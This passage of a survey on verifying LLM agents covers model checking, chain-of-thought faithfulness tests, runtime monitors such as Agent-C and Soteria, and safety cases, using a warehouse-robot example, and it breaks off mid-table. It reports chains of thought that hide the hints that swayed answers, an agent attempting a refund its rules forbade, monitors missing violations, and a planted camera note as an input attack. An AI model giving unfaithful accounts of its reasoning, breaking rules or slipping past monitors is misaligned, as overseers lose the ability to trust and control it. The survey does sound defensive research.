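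Model checking still applies in principle, because an LLM with fixed weights, a limited input length and a fixed rule for picking tokens is a finite system, so a checker could run it on every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different inputs of only ten tokens, which is too many to check. The checker would also need a property to check, and □(moving → B clear) has no meaning until someone specifies which pattern of numbers in the LLM amounts to the belief that the lane is clear. As Dalrymple and colleagues objected, nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a black box.

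### Written reasoning is not a program

Many LLMs write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text could serve as the missing program only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several tests of faithfulness. In one, researchers replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the LLM still gives the same answer, the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

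Another test adds a hint to a question, such as an answer that the user seems to favour, and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint when it changes the LLM's answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of the cases where the answer changed. Young cites an earlier study that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

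These figures come from exam questions, so they don't measure how often an agent's explanation of a tool call is faithful. They do show that a verifier can't assume it is. Explanations that are faithful nine times out of ten may greatly help someone monitoring the agent, but a proof has to cover the remaining cases too.

Even perfectly faithful reasoning records only how the LLM got from one prompt to one action, whereas a BDI plan is a program that also covers situations that haven't come up. Suppose an LLM controls the warehouse robot and writes, "The sensor reports a clear lane, so I will cross." We can't tell from this what it would have done if a worker had shouted "Stop" at the same moment. To find out, someone has to run the LLM again with the shout included in the prompt. A chain of thought is therefore comparable to a single run of a program, and checking it is closer to runtime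 monitoring than to model checking.

Researchers have looked for other things to check. *VReAct* (2026) points out that "verification" can mean anything from self-critique to formal proof in work on LLM agents. Because the term is so broad, it doesn't identify what a method checks. The important difference between methods is which object the checker searches.

### Asking the LLM in every state

The most direct method treats the LLM as a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of a task. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool for this. The user describes the task as a Markov decision process. The tool then works as follows:

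1. It turns the current state into an English prompt and asks the LLM for an action.
2. It parses the reply and adds to the graph only the states to which this action can lead.
3. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear.
4. Every state in the graph now has exactly one action, so the graph is a Markov chain. The model checker Storm computes the probability of the bad event in it.

Gross and colleagues tried three small tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into one of four holes. A move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise sideways. In the second task, a taxi must get to a gas station before it runs out of fuel. In the third, a trader buys and sells shares and must avoid bankruptcy. They tested five small open-weight LLMs on an ordinary computer and compared them with small networks that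 had learned each task by trial and error. The table gives the probability of the bad event:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

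Mistral satisfies the safety property because it never falls into a hole, whereas even the trained network falls in 18% of the time. But Mistral also never reaches the frisbee. The tool reached only four states with Mistral, and the shortest route to the frisbee covers seven squares. On this map, an agent can stay within four squares and avoid the holes only by answering "up" every time, which makes it slide back and forth along the top edge forever.

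DeepSeek-R1's perfect score in the taxi task also needs careful interpretation, because the tool asked it about only six states and counted two faulty answers, which the parser replaces with a default action. The result therefore applies to the combination of LLM, prompt wording and parser, and changing any of them requires a new check.

These LLMs are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform. The limits of the method matter more. An LLM normally samples each token according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that each state always gets the same answer. Without this, the tool could not assign a single action to each state and treat the result as the agent's behaviour.

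But with a fixed seed, the check covers only one of the many policies the LLM might follow. If an agent running without a fixed seed has a 1% chance of choosing differently at each decision, it has a 63% chance of departing from the checked policy at least once in 100 decisions. A better solution would be to label the arrows with the probability of each answer, as researchers have done for other randomised policies, but the software that Gross and colleagues used to run the LLMs doesn't provide these probabilities. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), a study of LLM agents that share memory, also assumes that answers are repeatable. Khan warns that even an LLM that always picks the most likely token is not fully deterministic in practice.

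The method also requires the LLM's input to contain only the current state. Most LLM agents keep the whole conversation in their input, so two different histories that lead to the same square count as two states. A move in Frozen Lake has up to three outcomes, which makes up to 59,049 histories after ten moves and about 3.5 billion after twenty. At one query per second, querying the LLM on every history would take 16 hours for ten moves and 110 years for twenty. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

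Within these limits, this is the closest counterpart to program model checking, because the tool runs the LLM itself and covers every reachable state. It checks only the LLM's actions in a modelled world, so it can't distinguish an agent that avoids a hole because it has understood the map from one that always answers "up". It also needs a model of the world, which Dennis and colleagues avoided by checking the agent's reasoning.

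### Turning a written plan into a graph

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, check a plan instead of the LLM that wrote it. They use problems from PlanBench, a collection of planning tests. Each problem describes in English the initial facts, the possible actions, a goal and a list of steps that may or may not reach it. An LLM translates the description into input for the model checker NuSMV. Every fact becomes a true-or-false variable, every action changes some of the variables if its preconditions hold, and a variable called "stage" keeps the steps in order. The LLM also writes the property to check, typically ◇goal. NuSMV then reports whether the translated plan reaches the goal.

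For comparison, Ramani and colleagues also asked the same LLMs to judge each plan directly, without a model checker:

| Method | No usable verdict | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o translates, NuSMV checks | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-5 translates, NuSMV checks | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-4o judges directly | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5 judges directly | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |

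F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted plans that are valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the system accepts. GPT-5 with NuSMV has a precision of 99.44% and a recall of 93.34%, which gives an F1 of 96.3%. These figures leave out the plans for which NuSMV could not read the translation. If we count those as failures, GPT-5's accuracy falls from 96% to about 89%.

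The 96.3% figure measures how well the whole system sorts valid plans from invalid ones on problems with known answers. It does not show that the system is sound. A sound checker never accepts an invalid plan, and about one in every 180 plans this system accepted was invalid. These errors probably come from the translation, not from NuSMV. Suppose the goal is to have the box on the far side, and the plan is "read the sensor, cross the lane, put down the box". The plan is invalid because the robot never picks up the box. But if the translation starts with the box already in the robot's gripper, NuSMV will correctly report that the translated plan succeeds.

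A verdict can also be correct even though the translation is wrong, and F1 still counts it as a success. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. The problem seems common, since *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

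GPT-5 did better without the model checker and took a third of the time. Ramani and colleagues reply that a direct judgement offers no formal guarantee, but NuSMV's guarantee covers only the translation. The practical advantage of having a translation is that a person can read it and find the box in the gripper, which they can't do if GPT-5 answers only "valid".

Exhaustive search adds little here. If the initial facts are fixed and each action has only one possible outcome, the graph contains a single path, and checking it means working through the steps in order. A model checker would be more useful for plans with branches or actions that can fail. The verdict also applies only to the plan that was checked, and the LLM may write a different one the next time it receives the same request.

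### Letting the LLM choose anything

In a third approach, *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) describes an LLM agent as a finite-state machine and treats the LLM as a "non-deterministic oracle" whose choices it does not try to predict. The machine represents the ordinary software around the LLM, which carries out tool calls, manages memory and waits for human approval. Wherever the LLM has to make a choice, the machine has a transition for each possible one.

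Suppose the LLM in the warehouse robot can choose *read sensor*, *move* or *wait*, and the controller carries out *move* only if the latest reading was "clear". The property "the robot moves only after a clear reading" holds in all runs, even if the LLM's choices are poor or adversarial. The property ◇done fails because the LLM can choose *wait* forever.

This model fixes the software around the LLM and allows the LLM to do anything. Dennis and colleagues do the reverse with BDI agents, fixing the agent's program and allowing any percepts so that they can examine its decisions. Both models over-approximate the possible behaviour. Because the LLM's decisions are unrestricted here, a pass shows that the controller blocks certain mistakes, but not that the LLM would avoid them. The checker can't even verify that the LLM reads the sensor before it asks to move.

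In the *AgentVerify* experiment, an agent based on GPT-4-turbo went through 15 invented scenarios, and the tool looked for violations in the recorded runs. This is runtime monitoring after the event, and it doesn't search all the LLM's possible choices. The tool's accuracy was 86.67%, equivalent to 13 of the 15 scenarios. Simple tests before and after each action reached 80%, or 12 of 15, and the difference is not statistically significant. The paper is better evidence that the idea can be written down than that it works. It is a preprint without peer review, and Dantas and colleagues rate it as having a high risk of bias.

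Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, also allow the AI to issue any action of the permitted types, but they prove in Dafny that the software around it enforces a stated policy for all of them. Their proof is for PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework for LLM agents. The theorem doesn't depend on the LLM's behaviour, so it still holds when someone replaces the LLM with a more capable one. It covers only actions and facts in the formal model. If the LLM may send messages, and a message persuades a worker to step into the lane, every action in the run could still have been permitted.

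### Testing stated beliefs for contradictions

An LLM can write a list of its beliefs, though it does not otherwise have one. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) uses such lists in a simulated city where three LLM agents deliver food, medicine and security. The districts use up these resources every turn, and their health declines when supplies run low. Before acting, an agent writes down where it is, what it is carrying and what it thinks the districts need.

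The system translates these statements into facts and rules for Clingo, a logic solver. Clingo tests whether the statements can all be true together under the rules of the game. For example, "I am in district 2" and "I am in district 3" can't both be true. When Clingo finds a contradiction, the system searches for the smallest group of statements that causes it and describes the problem to the agent in English. The agent can then revise its beliefs, with up to three attempts in all.

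This step checks that the agent's beliefs are consistent, which is a much weaker condition than the correct reasoning that Kostka and Chudziak say it ensures before the agent acts. An agent that is in district 3 but consistently believes it is in district 2 will pass, unless the solver already has its true position. The solver also checks only the beliefs, not the decision, so an agent can state that district 4 is about to run out of food and then take its food to district 2. As with a chain of thought, the stated beliefs may not be what led to the action. In a BDI agent, the beliefs do lead to the action, because the interpreter uses them to choose a plan.

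The check also applies to one list of beliefs at a time, while the agent is operating, whereas a model checker would examine every set of beliefs the agent could reach.

In tests with five LLMs, the effects on the city's health were mixed. GPT-4o did well with or without stated beliefs. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved when it both stated its beliefs and predicted what the other agents would do, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse when it did both than when it only made predictions. The experiment doesn't show what the solver contributed, because it included no agents whose stated beliefs went unchecked.

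### Small neural networks

If the agent is a small neural network, verifiers can analyse the weights themselves. Many such networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output relu(z), meaning z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, shows how two of them can test whether a number has reached a threshold. For a robot that may cross only if the nearest forklift is more than 12 metres away, with the distance d in whole metres, the network would compute

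relu(d − 12) − relu(d − 13)

and the robot would move only if the result is 1. A proof that it never moves too early has to consider which neurons are active:

- Up to 12 metres, both neurons output 0, so the result is 0.
- Between 12 and 13 metres, only the first is active, and the result is d − 12, which is less than 1.
- From 13 metres on, both are active, and the result is (d − 12) − (d − 13) = 1.

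The three cases cover every distance, including fractions of a metre that nobody has tested. The proof uses the network's weights rather than a sample of its answers. But a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so a hundred neurons can produce about 10³⁰.

An agent also acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues study ReLU agents in environments that can respond in several ways. They prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such an agent will ever reach a given state. The question becomes decidable if the property covers only a limited number of steps, although the time required can grow exponentially or worse. They recommend checking a limited number of steps to find bugs that appear after a few steps.

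These methods are hard to apply to large language models for several reasons. The number of cases to check becomes unmanageable long before a network reaches billions of weights. LLMs are also transformers, which multiply together values that depend on the input, so they don't divide into simple linear cases as the robot's network does. Gross and colleagues mention verification algorithms for transformers that classify text, but an LLM agent generates text, and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. One decision may therefore take thousands of passes through the network.

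A faster computer wouldn't remove the last obstacle, which is that a verifier can't state the theorem without an exact description of the inputs it covers. "Every distance up to 12 metres" is such a description, but nobody has an equally exact one for every prompt from which a competent reader would conclude that a forklift is near.

Gross gets around this by having an LLM write the small network. The LLM reads a formal description of the task and lists all the weights, without any training. Storm then checks the resulting policy in every reachable state. If the policy fails, the LLM receives the computed probability and some sample states, and can edit the weights. In all 18 runs, with two LLMs and three tasks, the LLM's first network achieved the highest probability that any policy could.

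A harder requirement about a fuel reserve shows why the check is still necessary. In one run, the LLM edited its network to match a list of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met the requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, it met the requirement again. Storm's results for one task also may not hold for another. Of six networks written for a transporter with two jobs, four also completed three jobs with certainty, but two did not.

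### A symbolic agent that uses an LLM

The LLM in Gross's experiment proposes something that a checker can examine, and is not used once the network is running. Many applications need an LLM during operation, for instance to read messages from workers. In these applications, a BDI agent can make the decisions while the LLM supplies information or suggestions. The *Safe-ROS* robot already has a similar structure, with ordinary navigation software in place of the LLM.

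| The LLM supplies | What a check of the BDI agent can prove | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Percepts from a fixed list | Whatever the LLM reports, the robot moves only if it believes the lane is clear | The reports are true |
| Proposals from a fixed list | Whatever the LLM proposes, the robot acts on it only if its own conditions hold | Useful proposals arrive, and the conditions rest on true beliefs |
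| New plans | Nothing, until someone repeats the check with the new plan | The property and the list of percepts still fit |

Percepts are the easiest case. AJPF explores every combination of percepts on the verifier's list, so its safety results don't depend on where the percepts come from. If an LLM replaces a laser scanner's software, the old proof still applies, provided that the interface rejects any output that isn't on the list and passes percepts on only at the times the check allowed.

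The proof does not establish that the percepts are true. Suppose the LLM wrongly reports a clear lane in at most one of every 1,000 readings. With 50 crossings a day, the chance of at least one crossing based on a false report is up to 5% per day. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, a 2026 preprint on clinical AI, distinguishes a pass rate on a sample of test cases from a guarantee for all inputs. The overall safety of a hybrid agent depends on both. Text in the input can also make the pass rate unreliable. If somebody sticks a note reading "the lane is clear" to the camera, the error rate measured in earlier trials may no longer apply.

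Proposals give the LLM more influence. It might read that an order is urgent and suggest crossing at once. The BDI agent could treat this as a percept and respond with the plan

`+proposed(cross) : {B clear} ← move`

A checker can prove that the robot never follows the LLM's suggestion to cross unless it believes the lane is clear. This protects the robot only if that belief doesn't come from the LLM. If the LLM also supplies the percept "clear", it can make the robot cross at any time, and the proof will still be correct. The designers should therefore take the percepts that these conditions depend on from a separate sensor. They also can't prove that the robot ever crosses unless they assume that the LLM eventually suggests crossing.

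If the LLM writes new plans, it changes the program, and the earlier proof no longer applies. The agent could wait to use each new plan until a checker has verified the extended program. With AJPF this might take minutes or hours, which is too slow for a robot in front of a forklift but perhaps acceptable for one that receives its plans overnight.

In this arrangement, the LLM's written reasoning becomes a program because an interpreter executes it. Young describes an earlier system by Lyu and colleagues that answers questions this way. The LLM translates a question into code, and running the code produces the answer, so the written steps are necessarily the ones that led to it. The translation can still be wrong, and Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, which nobody knows how to put into code.

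The main drawback of a hybrid design is that the BDI agent can act only on percepts and plans that somebody wrote down, while people use LLMs for situations that no programmer foresaw. Designers will be tempted to add a plan that carries out any LLM proposal the agent has no rule for. A model checker could verify that the agent follows this plan flawlessly, but the LLM would again make every unforeseen decision.

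## What can be guaranteed when only an agent's actions are checked?

Nobody can yet model check the reasoning of a large language model (LLM), but its actions are easier to examine. An LLM agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured messages such as `refund(order 17)` that ordinary software carries out. That software can record each call, compare it with a rule and refuse it if it breaks the rule, all without access to what the LLM believes. The properties that can be enforced this way are weaker, because they cover only actions. A rule can require that no refund comes before the return is confirmed, but not that the agent gave the refund because it believed the goods were back.

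In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) list typical rules for an agent's actions. For example, an agent may delete only what it owns, use a confirmation code only once, and give a sub-agent no more permissions than it has itself. They treat a run as a log of events and warn that a check can't detect anything the log leaves out. Suppose an agent must read an email before answering it, and the log records only reading and sending. An agent that leaks a password between the two still obeys the rule. One remedy is to permit only actions on an approved list, but this works only for actions that pass through the software doing the checking.

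### One rule and five tool calls

For example, an automaton with three states can check whether a shop's customer service agent follows the rule "no refund before the return is confirmed". The automaton starts in *Unconfirmed* and moves to *Confirmed* when the agent calls `confirm_return`. If the agent issues a refund in *Unconfirmed*, the automaton moves to *Violated* and stays there. All other calls leave the state unchanged.

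| Step | Tool call | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `identify_customer` | *Unconfirmed* |
| 2 | `get_order` | *Unconfirmed* |
| 3 | `send_return_label` | *Unconfirmed* |
| 4 | `refund` | *Violated* |
| 5 | `confirm_return` | *Violated* |

If the last two calls are swapped, the run ends in *Confirmed* and passes. If the automaton checks each call before the software executes it, the software can refuse the refund at step 4. The state then stays at *Unconfirmed*, and the agent can issue the refund after step 5.

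This automaton is too permissive in two ways. After one confirmation it allows any number of refunds, which the designer can fix by returning the automaton to *Unconfirmed* after each refund. It also doesn't track order numbers, so a confirmed return for order 17 permits a refund for order 18. To prevent this, the designer can run one copy of the automaton per order, or write a rule in first-order logic that requires every refund to have an earlier confirmation with the same order number.

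### Checking the workflow before it runs

Many developers build agents with frameworks such as LangGraph or CrewAI, in which they lay out the work as a graph whose nodes are LLM calls, tool calls, branching points and human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts this graph from four such frameworks and combines it with the automaton for a rule, as an ordinary model checker combines a system with a property.

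Suppose the LLM in the shop's workflow can either go to "confirm return" and then "refund", or go straight to "refund". The combined graph then contains a path through the shortcut to *Violated*, and the tool prints that path. Like *AgentVerify*, the tool treats every branch as possible, so a pass holds whatever the LLM chooses, but an alarm may be false because the LLM might never take the reported path.

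Xavier and colleagues prove that if the search finds no violation, no run through the graph breaks the rule. This guarantee holds only if the extracted graph is correct. In LangGraph, the tool identifies a human approval by looking for "human" in the step's name, so it misses approvals with other names and would count a step called `humanize_text` as an approval.

They tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, deliberately including typical mistakes. It found structural faults in five, including an email assistant that drafted replies to ordinary messages but had no step for sending them. Ten of the 18 had no human approval, though some arguably didn't need it. The largest combined graph had only 24 states, and the structural checks took about a tenth of a second on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes. The checks are fast because they treat each LLM call as a single node,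 however much reasoning happens inside it.

The method needs a graph that developers have fixed in advance. Many agents instead run an LLM in a loop and let it call any tool at any step. The graph of such an agent allows every order of calls, so the refund rule fails immediately and the developers learn nothing from the check. They have to enforce the rule while the agent runs.

### Refusing a call during the run

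In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) write each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, the trigger might be a payment, the condition an amount above a limit, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. They applied these rules to agents that run code, household agents and autonomous vehicles. Dantas and colleagues report that the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by the code agents and all hazardous actions by the household agents, and that each rule took only milliseconds to evaluate.

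*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the LLM is still writing it. A typical rule lets the agent retrieve an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. Agent-C translates the rule into logic and uses a logic solver to test whether the proposed call would break it. If it would, the LLM has to generate something else. With open-weight models, Agent-C can have the LLM rewrite a single argument. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so their models have to generate the whole call again.

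Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C and 100% with it, and GPT-5 went from 83.7% to 100%. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. On the shop tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B completed 26% without a safeguard, 37% with *AgentSpec* and 53% with Agent-C. Unlike AgentSpec's rules, Agent-C's can refer to data behind the tools, such as who owns an order.

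A system that blocks every call that breaks a rule should score 100% on a test that counts broken rules, unless it has a bug. The increase in completed tasks is more informative than the 100% score, because an agent that does nothing also obeys every rule.

The software that enforces the rules can also have bugs. Dantas and colleagues describe VeriGuard, a 2025 Google system that addresses this problem by generating a policy, verifying it offline with a theorem prover, and then using it as a runtime monitor. The proof shows that the policy meets its written specification.

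ProbGuard tries to warn of violations before they happen. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to estimate how likely the current run is to end in a violation. For example, if 30 of the 200 recorded runs that reached a certain state later broke a rule, the estimate for that state is 15%, and a monitor with a threshold of 10% raises an alarm there. Dantas and colleagues report that it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation in driving tests, without any false alarms, and reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in household agents. Its guarantee is statistical. With enough recordings, the estimates are probably close to the true probabilities, as long as the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recorded runs. Replacing the LLM with a new version could invalidate the estimates, whereas the automaton for the refund rule would still work.

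### Verifying the plan as well

A monitor can refuse a forbidden call, but by then the agent may have no permitted way left to finish its task. It also can't make the agent do something later, such as reading a file back after writing it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, therefore have the LLM write out a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program with branches, for instance "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse". Dafny, the language with a built-in proof checker, then tries to prove three things:

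- Every tool call in the plan has valid inputs.
- The plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end.
- Every path through the plan obeys the rules, including rules about what must happen later.

If a proof fails, the LLM receives a diagnosis and can revise the plan up to eight times. During execution, the LLM receives the remaining steps of the plan but may depart from them, and a monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule.

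They compared Soteria with an unprotected agent and three other safeguards, including *AgentSpec*, on newer versions of the airline and shop tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each LLM completed without breaking a rule, both with Soteria and with the best of the four alternatives.

| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Shop, best alternative | Shop, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
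| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, but the verified plans contributed little to this. On the airline tasks, verifying the plans without a monitor reduced violations from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor and a library of ready-made sub-plans reduced both to zero. The guarantee comes from the monitor, because the LLM can ignore a verified plan. The plan's main benefit seems to be showing the agent a permitted way to finish the task.

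Soteria is also expensive in conversations, because the LLM makes a new plan at every turn. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. A third set of tasks involves long series of operations on files and documents. Opus completed only 18.6% of these with Soteria. With no safeguard it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation.

### Safe actions and safe tasks

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 works on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents' plans. They searched six databases in May 2026, and a single reviewer selected the works from 71 distinct records. Three people later screened the results of a repeated search and agreed well with one another, but that search found ten eligible works that the original had missed.

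The evidence for nine main claims was graded with GRADE, a system from medicine. Two claims were rated "moderate" and seven "very low". "Very low" means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Most of the claims rest on one or two studies in a narrow field, so numbers such as ProbGuard's 65% are best read as results from one experiment.

None of the 38 works applies model checking to tasks as long as those in SWE-bench, where an agent may need hundreds of actions to fix a bug in real software. The verified systems handle tasks of 5 to 30 actions. A monitor can follow tasks of any length, but it examines only the calls the agent actually makes.

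The finding that Dantas and colleagues consider most important comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested a checker that examined each proposed action in τ-bench and sent unsafe ones back for revision. In one setting the checker intercepted 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. The table shows results for two of the settings, as percentages of all tasks.

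| Model and domain | Safeguard | Completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | None | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | Checker that knows the rules | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | None | 28.7 | 0.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Checker that knows the rules | 25.3 | 4.7 |

The 94% interception rate is measured per action and the other figures per task, and one missed violation is enough to make a whole task unsafe. If a checker misses 6% of violations independently and an agent attempts ten during a task, at least one gets through in 46% of such tasks. When the checker stops an agent several times before missing a violation, those stops raise the interception rate even though the task is unsafe.

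The agents completed almost no tasks safely even without the checker, and the checker helped GLM-4-9B a little on the airline tasks, so the results don't show that blocking unsafe actions ruins the agents' work. The checker was also not a formal monitor, because the same LLM chose the actions and judged them, using a different prompt for each. Both models are small, and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks safely with Soteria, although the results aren't directly comparable because the models and rules differed. The study does show that a high rate of blocked actions is poor evidence of safe service. Agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the checker.

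### From English to logic

A monitor enforces the formula it is given, and even specialists can get the formula wrong. An example policy in *Agentproof* is supposed to require approval for deploying software. Its formula, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires an approval after a deployment and before the next one, so an agent may deploy first and ask for approval afterwards. A single deployment that nobody ever approves also passes, because the automaton reports a violation only when a second deployment comes before the approval.

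In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions forbade this, and Agent-C prevented the refund. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. But Agent-C's formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this, the formula is weaker than the policy.

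LLMs can now draft such formulas, but their drafts need checking. Dantas and colleagues report scores of only 25% to 34% for translation into a planning language. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the lower one comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o's syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, so a syntax check would have caught few of its errors. GPT-5.4 scored much higher on strategic logic, at 86%, but that test used a different language and different examples, so the difference doesn't reflect progress alone.

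Soteria suggests that encoding rules correctly has become easier but is still a problem. An LLM drafted the rules, and He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks. The resulting rule sets contained 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When the researchers audited the results, they still had to correct wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones.

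An easy safeguard is to test each formula on short runs where the right answer is obvious. Suppose an LLM translates the refund rule as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation". This formula accepts the five-step run with the refund at step 4, which the rule is meant to forbid, so anyone who tests the formula on that run will notice the mistake.

### Several agents at work

When agents share data, the result can be wrong even if every agent follows its rules. Khan gives the example of a travel-booking system. One agent reads that a trip begins on 14 June. While it spends several seconds composing a reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June. It has obeyed the rule "look up the date before booking", so a monitor that checks only the order of the calls would not detect the error.

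Database designers have known about such faults for decades, but an LLM makes them more likely because it may take seconds or minutes between reading a record and acting on it. Khan formally defined four kinds of fault and used a model checker to find an example of each in a model with two agents and at most four operations. He used a second tool to prove that his detectors report a fault exactly when the formal definition is met. In tests with GPT-4o, outdated information affected 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the task. He designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce such results, so these figures don't show how common the fault is in practice. But he also reproduced a related fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where one update silently overwrote another.

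There are two standard remedies. The system can lock the record while the LLM is working, which multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alternatively, it can check just before the final step whether the record has changed, and restart the LLM if it has. This used about 8% more tokens on one task. Either remedy would have prevented the wrong booking in the travel example. Checking after the final step would be too late, since an agent can't take back an email or a payment.

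Delegation makes even the log ambiguous. Barke and Murali consider the rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. If an agent acquires a file and hands the work to a sub-agent, the log may record the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes, depending on how the designers define the events. The same run then obeys the rule in one log and breaks it in the other. The designers therefore have to specify how the system writes its log as carefully as they specify the rule.

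Agents that negotiate with each other can also have opposing interests. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) check each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other side receives it, a method they describe as much lighter than model checking. When two agents bargained, a fixed protocol raised the agreement rate from about 97% and 93% in free conversation to 100% for both LLMs tested. When three agents had to divide goods fairly, the success rate was only 4.2%.

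In a sealed-bid auction where bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, one LLM did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one, although its bids were usually close. The item went to the right bidder every time. A message check can guarantee that a bid has the right form, but not that it is truthful, because only the bidder knows what the item is worth to it.

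## What can a passed check contribute to certification?

Knowing that a machine's program satisfies a property isn't enough to decide whether the machine may operate around people. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define certification as an independent body determining that a system complies with regulations. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets for safe design and operation. Certifiers usually rely on standards, in which panels of experts explain how to demonstrate compliance. The decision is legal rather than scientific. A certificate means that the machine legally counts as "safe enough" and that the risk of using it is acceptable. It doesn't guarantee that the machine is safe, as Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous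 Systems*.

Developers often support their application for certification with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. An argument for a robot in a warehouse doesn't carry over to the same robot in a hospital, because some of the smaller claims are about the warehouse.

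### A safety case for the crossing

The robot that crosses the forklift lane can serve as an example, with invented figures. Suppose the certifier accepts at most ten collisions with forklifts per million crossings. With the earlier limits of 4 seconds for the robot and 3 metres per second for forklifts, only a forklift within 12 metres at the time of the sensor reading can hit it. The developers then need evidence for five claims:

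| Claim | Evidence | Failures allowed per million crossings |
|---|---|---|
| The program orders a crossing only if the robot believes the lane is clear, and the robot forms this belief only after a sensor report | Model check | 0 |
| When the sensor reports a clear lane, no forklift is within 12 metres | Trials with real forklifts | 4 |
| No forklift exceeds 3 metres per second | Inspections and maintenance records for the speed limiters | 2 |
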